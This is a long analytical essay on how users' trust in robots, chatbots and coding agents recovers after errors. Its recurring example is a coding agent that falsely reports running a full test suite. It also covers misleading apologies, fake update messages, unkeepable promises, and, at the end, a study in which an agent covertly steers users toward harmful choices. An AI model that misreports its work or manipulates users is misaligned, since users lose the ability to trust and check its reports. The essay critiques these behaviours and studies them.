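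People do seem to react to repeated failures regardless of what the machine says about them. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their power to restore a robot's perceived ability and integrity as violations accumulated. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four strategies tested fully restored trust in a robot's integrity after several violations. It reasonably cautions that the violations may have followed each other too closely for trust to recover.

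The second view is more useful for deciding when to rely on the agent day to day, because the developer can act on it without knowing what the agent intended. To find out whether the problem goes beyond long sessions, she could rerun the tests for 20 of the other reports, which would take 100 minutes. If one in ten of those reports is false, she has an 88% chance of catching at least one. If she finds none, she can reasonably limit her checks to long sessions.

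The first view is more useful when she has to decide whom to hold responsible. An agent can't compensate her for the lost afternoon, and blaming it may distract her from the people who wrote its instructions, chose how to train it and decided that its reports needed no proof. She can judge their honesty as she would any other person's, and they can give the reasons they had at the time.

The question of intention still matters after an error rate has been measured, because the rate covers only the kinds of claim that were checked. Twenty accurate test reports give the developer very little evidence about a different kind of claim, such as whether a backup exists. To judge that claim, she has to rely on some idea of why the earlier reports were false. If the agent had lost track of a long session, its claim about backups in a short session is probably fine. If it tends to produce whatever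 the user wants to read, a welcome claim about backups needs checking before she deletes anything.

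## Apologies, explanations and promises from chatbots and robots

When a developer tells a coding agent that its test report was false, the agent will probably apologise. Chatbots built on language models apologise a lot, as Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who's Sorry Now*, often when a user points out a wrong answer. The agent may also give a reason for the mistake or an assurance about next time. Both are new self-descriptions, and the developer has just learned that this agent's self-descriptions can be false.

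### Four kinds of reply

Researchers who study trust in robots usually compare four strategies. Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), define an apology as an expression of remorse or regret, a denial as a rejection of blame that often shifts it elsewhere, an explanation as the reasoning behind the failure, and a promise as a stated intention to do better. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations by informing the person. Forgiving an agent changes how a developer feels about it, while information can change which of its reports she checks.

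Real apologies often combine these strategies. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. A developer can test an offer of repair the same day, but can test a promise only later. She can seldom test an explanation without a log, and she can't test regret.

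The mixture may be one reason why experiments with robots disagree so much. Esterwood and Robert reviewed the earlier ones and found these results (some studies tested several strategies):

| Strategy | Studies in which it repaired trust | Studies in which it did not | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 3 | 1 in which it lowered trust |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 1 in which it failed to repair trust in competence and lowered trust in integrity |
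| Explanation | 1 | 3 | 1 in which it only made the robot seem less deceitful |
| Promise | 0 | 0 | 1 in which it worked only with an explanation, 1 in which it repaired only benevolence |

A count like this doesn't account for the size of each study or the seriousness of the failure. Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total. Each study included a group whose robot did not try to repair trust. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, where both work, they found that the strategies had limited success in restoring trustworthiness and that some worked better than others.

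### Which apology people choose

Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between a chatbot's apologies in short conversations with a fictional user, Alice. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked solving problems and working in teams. In another, it got the time of her booking wrong. In a third, it cited a paper that did not exist. Alice objected each time, and the participant picked one of two replies, which contained the same correction but began with different apologies.

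The researchers wrote three styles of apology. The rote one was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory one added a cause. For example, after inventing a citation, the chatbot wrote that it produced answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. The empathic one began with "I'm so sorry" or similar words and described the harm, such as wasted research time.

| Mistake | Order of preference | Which differences were statistically significant |
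|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All of them |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat both others, which did not differ |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

The invented citation is the closest of these mistakes to a false completion report, because in both cases the machine presents something as real that doesn't exist. People also had no clear preference among the apologies for it. Ashktorab and colleagues write in their discussion that participants preferred the explanatory apology in every scenario except the biased one, but that claim is too strong for the citation. The p-value for the explanatory apology against the rote one was 0.040, above the significance threshold of about 0.017 that the researchers had set to account for multiple comparisons.

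These results are stated preferences, and the apology people prefer may not be one that restores trust. About half of those who chose the explanatory apology (50.66%) said they liked getting an explanation. Only 4.5% mentioned trustworthiness, and 0.19% said it would make them more likely to use the chatbot again. People answered in their own words, so some may have felt more trust without writing it down. Among those who did not choose the explanatory apology, 12.39% called it an excuse or an attempt to shift blame, and 6.76% said the explanation made the chatbot less credible.

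The study's trust ratings measured reactions to the mistakes, not to the apologies. Participants rated how much they would trust a chatbot to be right next time if it had made each mistake. They gave lower ratings for the invented citation than for the wrong booking time, although they rated the two about equally on how angry they would be and whether they would stop using the chatbot. Nobody in the experiment worked with a chatbot, so the study provides no evidence about reliance.

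In the conversation about the citation, Alice looks up the first paper and finds that it doesn't exist. The chatbot offers another one, and she replies, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" Ashktorab and colleagues gave every conversation the same happy ending so that only the apology would vary, and they made the replacement correct by design. But a real user who behaved like Alice would accept an unchecked citation from a source that had just invented one. None of the replies participants could choose from helped her check the new paper, for example by linking to it.

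An explanatory apology can also be false. A chatbot without a search tool can truthfully say that it does not verify its answers in real time, but an agent that has a search tool and did not use it would misdescribe its tools by saying the same. A true explanation may still be too general to help. "I generate responses based on patterns" applies to every answer the chatbot gives, but a developer who reads "I ran only the tax test file" knows to run the other 29 test files.

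Preferences also differed between people. Those who enjoyed chatting with chatbots tended to prefer the empathic apology, and those who didn't, the rote one. People who wanted to understand and control the chatbot preferred the explanatory one. Ashktorab and colleagues discuss assistants that would learn each user's preferences over time, but warn that chatbots' tendency to flatter could interfere. Such an assistant would also get better at ending complaints even if its reports stayed just as unreliable.

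### What an apology does to ratings

Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, measured the trust of 357 people who talked to a conversational agent in a simulated online shop. The agent either misunderstood the customer or failed to understand at all, then tried to repair trust by apologising, explaining its error, offering alternative options or asking a question. The idea of offering options came from research on explainable AI, where a "counterfactual" shows what would have led to a different result.

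Apologising, explaining and offering options each led to higher trust after the conversation than no repair did, but asking questions did not. Konopka and Wiesche found no significant difference overall between the human-like repairs (apologising, asking) and the system-like ones (explaining, offering options). If the participants were spread evenly, each repair had only about 70 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, a maker that replaced its agent's apologies with useful information would probably lose little trust.

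Repairs that the agent made alone also worked better than repairs that needed the customer's help, which may explain why asking questions did so badly. People who contact customer service want an answer, and a question gives them more work. In the tax example, however, the agent could have asked, "Do you want all thirty test files or just the one for this code?" Replying would have taken the developer ten seconds and saved her two hours of rework. A maker that chose repairs by how much they raise trust ratings straight after a conversation would drop questions like this.

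The shop experiment also differs from cases where users discover a falsehood. The customer can see at once that the agent has misunderstood her, and the agent has not claimed to have done anything that it hadn't. This is a competence violation, which people forgive fairly readily. The experiment with the robot that lied about the police gives a better idea of how people react to an apology after deliberate deception.

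### Blaming something else

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, recorded what people did after each message, as well as what they felt. Their participants played hospital workers who had to get medicine to patients. For each of 60 deliveries, they could send a robot on its own or steer it by hand. The robot failed a quarter of the time when it went alone, and it followed each failure with one of four messages:

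- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation that included a fix, such as that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a staff member had cleaned the lens
- an apology with a promise that it would not happen again
- a denial that blamed something else, such as the room information it had received

Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model in which each person is in a state of either high or low trust at any moment. The model infers the state from the person's choices, and they report that it matched people's own trust ratings. With high trust, people sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and on 91% of the complicated ones. With low trust, they did so about half the time. The messages had these effects on trust after a failure:

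| Message | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation with a fix | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

The differences in reliance are smaller than the differences in trust, because people with low trust still delegated half the time. In the model, someone whose trust was high before a failure would send the robot alone on the next simple delivery 94% of the time after a denial and 84% after an apology and promise. For someone whose trust was already low, a successful delivery did more to restore trust than any message. One success restored high trust 21% of the time, twice as often as the best explanation.

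Of the 19 people recruited for the experiment, three did not take it seriously, which left 16. Even if those 16 had delegated every delivery, each message would have followed only about 60 failures, so the order of the middle rows could easily be due to chance.

The denial looks worse in light of the scoring than it does from the model's figures alone. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average, 17.5 fewer than steering. Delegating would have scored higher only if the robot had succeeded more than about 87% of the time. The participants who lost trust after a failure were therefore adjusting in the right direction, and the denial did the most to stop them. Participants who kept sending the robot had some excuse, since steering by hand was tedious,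 everyone received the same $12, and nobody knew the success rate at the start.

The causes the robot gave for its failures were also fictional. Its success rate was fixed in advance, so a smudged camera was no more likely to be involved when the robot mentioned one. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that shift blame away from a robot that is at fault, but they consider a truthful denial acceptable.

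In other experiments, people rated agents higher when they took the blame. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* reports an online study in which 37 people found AI agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted the blame and apologised sincerely than when they blamed others. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* describes two further studies with the same result for failures of competence. In one, the robot either blamed itself ("Sorry, I was too timid to ask questions") or blamed the customer's ambiguous question.

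The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Someone can like an agent for admitting a mistake and still give it less work, because the admission suggests that the next job may go wrong too. If the room information was at fault, though, the robot is as good as it was before. Appearance may also matter. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which human-like agents restored more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents did better by blaming their surroundings. *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2021) also reports that recovery depends partly on how human-like a robot looks. A coding agent writes "I" but appears in a plain text window, so it isn't obvious which result applies.

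The most effective wording may be false, which creates a conflict for an agent's maker. Suppose a company tries several replies to complaints about false test reports and keeps the one after which the most developers go on accepting reports. That reply might well be "The test runner timed out." If timeouts cause one false report in five, an agent that always gives this explanation will be wrong four times out of five. Developers who believe it will fix their test runners and stop checking the reports. The company will count the repair as a success because reliance is back to its old level, even though a second false self-description has led developers to trust the agent too much again.

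It helps a developer to know the true cause of a failure, whether or not the agent was at fault. Telling agents to always blame themselves would not solve the problem, because sometimes the test server really is down. A developer who then reads "That was my mistake" will doubt the agent and leave the server broken. If the cause was a timeout, she can usually find it in a log.

### Three violations in a row

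An apology may work once and fail when the same thing happens again. Esterwood and Robert tested this with a virtual warehouse in their 2022 experiment. A robot brought ten boxes, one at a time, to each of the 100 participants, who compared the serial number with the one on a monitor and approved or rejected the box. Loading a correct box earned a point, loading a wrong one lost a point, and rejecting a box cost nothing. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. After each error, it used the same strategy or, in the comparison group, remained silent:

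| Strategy | What the robot said |
|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." |

How well a strategy worked depended on whether participants liked the idea of working with robots. This attitude made the most difference at the second error, and it affected promises more than any other strategy. It might explain some of the conflicting results in earlier studies, but the finding is tentative because each group had about 20 people. The explanation was also weak, because it only repeated what the participant could already see.

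Esterwood and Robert (2023) followed this with a separate, larger experiment in *Three Strikes and you are out!*. It had 240 participants, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*. Here too, a robot made three mistakes and answered with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None fully restored the robot's overall trustworthiness, or its perceived ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence about equally well. Denials did worst throughout.

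So people came away thinking that the robot meant well but wasn't very good at its job, which is a fair description of a machine that makes three errors in a short task and apologizes for them. In the World Economic Forum's article, Esterwood says that a robot may not get the opportunity to do better, and Robert adds that people may work around it. Either response would be an overcorrection if the robot had improved, but an apology is no evidence of improvement. The reported results are ratings, so they don't show whether anyone did work around the robot.

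Trust should not recover completely after a robot makes mistakes. Suppose a worker expects a robot to get 19 boxes in 20 right, and is as confident of this as if she had watched it pick 20. She then watches it pick ten more and get three wrong, as in the 2022 task. She now has the equivalent of 26 correct boxes out of 30, so her estimate should drop from 95% to 87%. If an apology returned her estimate to 95%, she would be ignoring the errors she saw. A partial recovery after three failures is therefore appropriate, although the ratings are too abstract to show whether people's trust ended up at the right level.

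Robert suggests that full recovery of trust may be impossible after three violations. The result is weaker than the title implies, because it doesn't show how a long run of correct work after the third mistake would have affected trust. In the money game, a partner who behaved fairly for a few rounds regained most of the trust of people he had not lied to, without sending them any messages.

Denials were the least effective response to repeated failures in the 2022 warehouse study, but the hospital robot's denials were the most effective at keeping trust high. This may be because only the warehouse participants could check whether a denial was true. The monitor showed the right serial number, so they could see that "I picked the correct box" was false, while hospital workers had no way of knowing whether the room information was wrong. This explanation would also fit the job-interview experiments,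 in which a denial backfired once an official ruling contradicted it.

### "It won't happen again"

Unlike an apology, a promise to do better can be broken. *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) reports an online study of a robot that repeatedly gave information in words that did not match its other signals. When the robot promised to do better and then failed again, participants' trust fell significantly compared with a robot that had only given a general apology. The study measured trust but did not have people hand tasks to the robot.

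A second failure seems worse after a promise than after an apology because it also makes the promise false. A developer who was told "I'll run every test from now on" will probably be angrier about the next false report than one who was told "Sorry about that."

Promises between people also depend on memory, which an agent may lack. Ashktorab and colleagues describe customer-service bots that reset to a standard configuration for each conversation, and personal assistants that can build up a history with one user. Coding agents vary in the same way, depending on the product and its settings. If nothing from today's session is available tomorrow, an agent that promises to behave differently tomorrow is claiming an ability it does not have, so the promise is false when the agent makes it. Accurate reports in the next session would not make it true, because the agent would have produced them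 without knowing about the promise.

What the promise is worth depends on where it is stored:

| Where the promise is | Which reports it can affect | How the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation only | Later ones in the same session, if the agent can still read that part of the conversation | Look at which tests the agent runs next |
| In a notes or instruction file that the agent loads at the start | Those in later sessions too, if the agent follows the file | Open the file, then look at the tests |
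| In a change that the maker has made to the product | Those of every user | Compare error rates before and after the change |

Suppose one in ten of the agent's test reports is false, and it makes the promise with three reports left in the session. If it keeps its word for those three but the promise has no effect in later sessions, about 9.7 of the next 100 reports will be false instead of ten. Rerunning the tests would still be worthwhile, so a developer who stops because of the promise has relapsed into trusting the agent too much.

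Some users seem ready to believe such promises. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked for reactions to the chatbot's mistakes, 14.43% of the comments on the invented citation and 10.26% of those on the wrong booking time expressed a belief that the AI could improve. One participant thought the booking error should be enough for it to "learn and make sure it does not make the same mistake again." People can reasonably expect this of a colleague they correct, but usually not of a chatbot unless the product saves the correction. Otherwise, an assurance from the chatbot will confirm the user's mistaken belief that it learns from being corrected.

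In the money game, a promise helped most when the partner had not lied before. An agent's first promise may therefore persuade its user most, when she has no evidence of whether it can keep its promises. If the same false report then appears in a new session, she may conclude that the agent broke its promise, treat this as an integrity violation and start to doubt everything it reports. It would be more accurate to conclude that the agent misdescribed its memory. She would then need only to save the instruction herself and ignore the agent's assurances about future sessions.

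The hospital experiment happened to test promises under similar conditions. Each delivery introduced a robot with a new name, so the next robot a participant dealt with was not the one that had promised to do better. The combined apology and promise did worst at preserving high trust. The long explanation also contained an assurance, but it was based on a person having cleaned the lens. That assurance did not depend on the robot's memory, and a hospital worker could check the lens.

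An agent could offer the developer something similar: "I will run all thirty test files for the rest of this session. A new session won't know this unless you save it as an instruction." This is less comforting than "It won't happen again" and might well get lower trust ratings, but it is accurate and tells her what she can do. The agent might still not follow the saved instruction. If the instruction halved the rate of false reports from 10% to 5%, the rate would still be above the 4.2% threshold, and she should keep rerunning the tests.

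## How reliance returns after an error: the trivia experiment and related studies

If a developer keeps using an agent after catching a false test report, most of its later reports will probably be true. Several experiments have measured how quickly trust returns when an error is followed by a run of correct output. Almost all of them used ordinary mistakes, which users are likely to treat as competence violations. Trust would probably recover more slowly after something that looks like a lie, as it did in the money game.

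### Twenty trivia answers

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. For each answer, participants rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall. Each participant received one of three mitigations: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and control the system.

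Trust dropped immediately after the wrong answer and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, meaning that each doubling of the number of correct answers added the same amount of trust. Half of the recovery over the remaining 17 answers would come by about the fourth. Doubling the total recovery would have taken 289 correct answers in all.

Ratings of individual answers recovered much faster than trust in the model, partly because the two questions measured different things. A rating of the ninth answer concerns only that answer, while trust in the model reflects everything the person has seen, including the earlier error. Similarly, a developer who has seen the test output can believe today's report and still doubt tomorrow's.

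None of the three mitigations worked better than the others. There was no untreated group for comparison, so all three may have helped equally or none may have helped. Neither a confidence score nor a general account of the system's abilities explains what went wrong with the third answer.

Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may "irrevocably damage" users' trust calibration. Participants' comments partly support this, because they expressed lasting distrust even though the later answers were accurate. But a logarithmic curve never flattens completely, and 17 trivia answers are too few to show that any damage is permanent.

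### Faults in simulated plants

Lee and Moray found gradual recovery much earlier, in a 1992 study of people who ran a simulated industrial plant and could switch between automatic and manual control. Operators' trust fell when the system developed a fault, then slowly rose again. Lee and Moray modeled this with a "trust transfer function", an equation in which trust at one moment depends partly on trust the moment before, so the effect of a fault takes time to fade.

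They also proposed a model in which operators' use of automatic control depends on their trust in the controller and their confidence in doing the job by hand. Someone with low trust may therefore keep using the automation because she trusts herself even less. A developer who can't write the tax code herself may keep delegating it after several false reports, and an observer could easily mistake this for renewed trust.

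Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators used the automation they trusted, and that the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. This makes sense, since monitoring takes effort, but it means that as a user's trust returns after a false report, she checks less and so collects less evidence about whether that trust is justified.

Telling people about a system's limits beforehand may prevent the drop in trust. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, studied people's first drive with an automated vehicle. Drivers' trust fell after malfunctions and after moments when they had to take over, then recovered during error-free driving. People who had received clear information about the system in advance did not show this temporary decline. For an agent, the equivalent would be a notice that its test reports sometimes cover only part of the suite. A developer who has read the notice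 and already checks the reports has less reason to revise her trust in the agent when she catches a partial one.

### One wrong image in fourteen

The error in the trivia experiment always came third, so the results can't show whether its position mattered. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the position in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people to work with an image classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw 14 images. The classifier got all of them right for some people, and for the rest it flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The error was either severe or mild, based on how 117 other people had judged it in an earlier test.

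Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. Timing alone made little difference, with an average of 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. Severity and timing together made a larger difference, with trust averaging 2.72 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one. These effects came mainly from the military setting, where people who saw a severe late error rated their trust about 0.85 points lower than people who saw no errors. In the social media setting, no differences between individual conditions were significant.

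The evidence for timing is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The most direct test would compare a severe error on the last image with one on the first, but Freel and colleagues do not list this comparison among their significant differences. In the military setting, people who saw a severe error at the start seem to have stayed wary anyway.

Participants rated their trust only once, so the evidence of recovery comes from their comments. One person who saw the error first wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Another who saw the same pattern concluded that all the correct answers afterwards didn't "mean anything" because the classifier could still make substantial mistakes.

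In every group that saw an error, the classifier got 13 of 14 images right. If its error rate was constant, the position of the error was not evidence of how accurate it was, and people should have ended up with the same trust wherever the error occurred. A late error deserves more weight only if the system might have changed. There is little reason to suspect that over 14 images in one sitting, but it is a reasonable concern with a coding agent, whose maker may have replaced the model since last week.

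Freel and colleagues worry that designers could exploit these reactions by arranging outputs so that a session ends positively. Sessions with coding agents already have a similar structure. They usually finish with a completion report, so the developer reads a confident summary last, however badly the earlier work went.

The severity of an error is a better reason than its timing for changing one's behaviour. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." A serious error shows how much a user could lose, though it doesn't make another error more likely. Under the threshold rule, a larger loss justifies checking even when errors are rare. A trust rating can't separate a user's judgment of how likely errors are from their judgment of how much an error could harm them.

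Chatbot users describe a similar distinction. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people react to invented answers, one participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in unfamiliar areas but relied heavily on it for everyday questions and purchases. Of all participants, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small decrease and 31% a significant one. Some people in the last group had not known about hallucinations and probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example.

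### Recovery with an explanation or an update

Some messages bring trust back further than correct performance does. In the experiment reported in *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called the robot to help with a fire, and it declined. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions it was available again after 30 seconds. The game asked players to rate their trust from 1 to 10 throughout:

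| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation didn't prevent the drop, but players who received it regained almost all the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. *When Robots Say No* also reports a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game, which showed almost no advantage from the explanation. Trust fell by 6.4 points without it and 5.8 points with it, a small difference even though only the first drop is statistically significant.

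The robot refused because it really was helping someone else. Its refusal was therefore neither an error nor a falsehood, and its true explanation gave players a good reason to trust it again. A developer who has caught a false report needs to know whether the next one will be true, and a good reason for the false one doesn't necessarily show that.

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested messages with much less to support them. With advice from a simulated AI, 150 participants classified shapes and 150 classified animals. The AI was 80% accurate in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% again in the third. Before the third phase, each of four groups per task read a different message, in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had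 been updated. A fifth group read no message.

Trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. Without a message, the return to 80% accuracy only partly restored trust, which seems sensible because people had just seen the AI get most things wrong. The update message raised trust above its starting level and left it about 0.7 points higher than no message in both tasks. Apology came second, and denial did worst.

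The update was fake. The AI followed the same script in every group, and the researchers added a six-second delay to make the update look authentic. A participant who believed the message could reasonably ignore the bad phase and return to her original trust, but she had no reason to trust the AI more than she had at first, because it was no more accurate in the third phase than in the first. An agent's maker could produce the same effect without lying. New models come out often, so the company can usually announce one soon after a complaint, whether or not the new model does anything about false reports.

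Pareek and colleagues also recorded whether participants accepted the AI's answers. Half of the images showed things participants couldn't identify, such as invented shapes or a markhor (a wild goat). Participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer on one of these if it had just got a familiar image right, with odds about 1.6 times as high. Developers may similarly believe a claim they can't check because the agent was right about one they could. That inference is sound only if the agent is about equally reliable on both kinds of claim.

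Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had already found a similar problem with explanations in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). They ran three studies with students at Cameron University and found that explaining why an automated aid might make mistakes increased people's reliance on it, even when that reliance was unwarranted. Perhaps people find an error less alarming once they have an explanation for it.

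### Bets and estimates

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) had people bet on an AI's answers to trivia and maths questions. Unlike ratings, the bets had consequences. The questions looked answerable but lacked a key piece of information, so participants had little to go on except the AI. Bets normally rose over the course of the experiment, but they fell after the AI gave wrong answers with high confidence. The AI's stated confidence was a self-description, so a confident wrong answer is closer to a false completion report than a plain wrong answer would be.

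People can also react too strongly to a single bad outcome. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes a prediction task in which some participants learned after each round how well they and the AI had done. Their trust grew as they saw accurate predictions. When they had followed the AI and it did worse than their own judgment, they trusted it less in later rounds, and their predictions got worse as a result. They seem to have overcorrected, because the AI's help was still worth having.

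The finding comes from exploratory analysis, though, and participants who received no feedback showed a weaker version of the pattern, just short of statistical significance. They could not have been reacting to bad outcomes they never saw, so part of the effect may have another cause.

### How many true reports it takes

How far should a developer's estimate move after one false report, and how quickly should it come back? Suppose she begins from even odds, as if she had already seen one true report and one false one. She then adds each report that she checks to the count. Her estimate of the chance that the next report is false is

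p = (false reports + 1) / (all checked reports + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The table uses it for three developers who each catch one false test report. Rerunning the tests takes 5 minutes and missing a failure wastes 120, so the threshold is 5/120, or about 4.2%, as in the tax example.

| Reports checked before, all true | Estimate before the discovery | Estimate after it | Further checked, true reports needed to fall below 4.2% |
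|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1/50 = 2.0% | 2/51 = 3.9% | None |
| 10 | 1/12 = 8.3% | 2/13 = 15.4% | 36 |
| 0 | 1/2 = 50% | 2/3 = 66.7% | 46 |

The first developer can go back to accepting test reports because her estimate is still just under the threshold. She has learned from the falsehood, which nearly doubled her estimate, though someone watching her might think she had ignored it. If she caught a second false report next, her estimate would rise to 3/52, or 5.8%, and she should start rerunning the tests.

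The second developer should keep checking. Suppose she reruns the tests for the next 12 reports, finds them all true and stops because the agent seems to be back to normal. This is a relapse, because her estimate should then be 2/25, or 8%, and at that rate accepting a report unchecked loses her 9.6 minutes on average, while a check takes 5. After she has accepted another 24 reports unchecked, 36 reports will have passed since the discovery, and she may feel that the agent has earned her trust. Her estimate should still be 8%, because the reports she didn't check are not evidence of the agent's accuracy.

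The third row describes the developer in the tax example, who had accepted about forty earlier messages without checking any of them. Those messages made the agent seem reliable but gave her no evidence that it was. To get below the threshold, she needs to check 46 reports and find them true. This takes nearly four hours of rerunning tests, but each check is worth the time as long as her estimate is above 4.2%.

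The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every test report has the same chance of being false, and one false report doesn't make the next more likely. If false reports cluster at the end of long sessions, she needs a separate count for those.
- The agent, its instructions and the type of work stay the same.
- Rerunning the tests always exposes a false report.
- False reports don't come to light unless she checks them. This is too strict for test reports, because broken code often causes trouble later. If half of all false reports surfaced without a check, an uneventful unchecked report would be worth about half a checked one. The developer with forty of them would estimate about 9% after the discovery, which is still well above the threshold.
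- She begins from even odds. If she had reason to expect one false report in 20, and held this belief as firmly as if she had checked 20 reports herself, the second developer would be at 6.5% after the discovery and would need 18 more checks instead of 36.

Participants' initial expectations also affect how to judge their reactions in the trivia experiment. Someone who began from even odds would put the chance of a wrong answer at 25% after two correct ones and 40% after the error. Three more correct answers would bring her back to 25%, and she would end at 9%, so she should trust the model more than before the error. Someone who had expected one wrong answer in 20, again as firmly as if she had seen 20 answers, would go from 4.5% to 8.7% after the error and end at 5%, almost back where she was. In either case, strong distrust at the end would be an overcorrection. Recovery should also slow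 down, because each correct answer changes the estimate less than the one before.

If the maker replaces the model and nothing carries over from the old one, the developer is back at even odds and must check 23 reports in a row and find them all true to get below the threshold. A truthful message that the model has been updated is therefore a reason to check more for a while, unless it comes with evidence that the new model misreports less often. But in Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the message raised people's trust.

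### Approvals and interruptions with experience

Users' oversight of agents can loosen over months of use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can let it work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

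Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but notes that some of the increase may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. The users who reached 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. The group also excludes anyone who left earlier after a bad experience.

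Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. Some of the increase would happen even without closer attention, because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, while those on automatic approval have to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing context or corrections. In 7% of cases, users wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing or committing the code.

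Neither figure measures whether people check completion reports. People interrupt an agent while it is working, before it writes the report. Approvals are more closely related, because the developer in the tax example would have seen a request to run a single test file and could have guessed that the final message was wrong. If she switched to automatic approval, she would lose that clue, unless she had been clicking "approve" without reading.

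The trend could be learning or relapse, depending on how reliable the agent was at the time. Anthropic gives some indication of this for its own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the staff stepped in less because the agent had improved, the change was warranted. But an agent can succeed at a task and still describe its work inaccurately, and Anthropic's employees know the product far better than most customers do.

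How people respond when a session goes wrong seems to depend on how well they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and has Claude rate each user's expertise at the task. An expert's typical prompt set off 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's. When sessions ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or visible frustration, novices abandoned 19% of them, meaning the session failed without producing any code. Everyone else abandoned 5–7%.

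The rating partly depends on what the user asks the agent to verify, so people who check more are more likely to count as experts. The data also don't show how many of the troubled sessions involved a false report, or whether novices who gave up on one session came back for another. Lee and Moray's model suggests why giving up might mean something different for novices. An expert who stops trusting the agent can do the work by hand, but a novice often can't, so she may give up the task as well. Giving up was probably an overcorrection for some novices, since 60% of troubled novice sessions still ended in at least partial success.

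## Whether distrust spreads to other AI systems

The developer who caught her coding agent in a false test report probably uses other AI products too. If she starts checking those as well, she may be right to, or she may be blaming tools that had nothing to do with the false report. Experiments suggest that people think somewhat less of other AI systems after one misbehaves, but there is much less evidence on whether they then use those systems differently.

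### An adviser with a hidden aim

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people in the United States asked an AI agent for advice. The researchers had instructed the agent to steer each person towards something harmful without admitting it. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Because the agent concealed why it gave its advice, the study is closer to a case of an agent misstating its reasons than to one of an agent falsely reporting that it finished a task.

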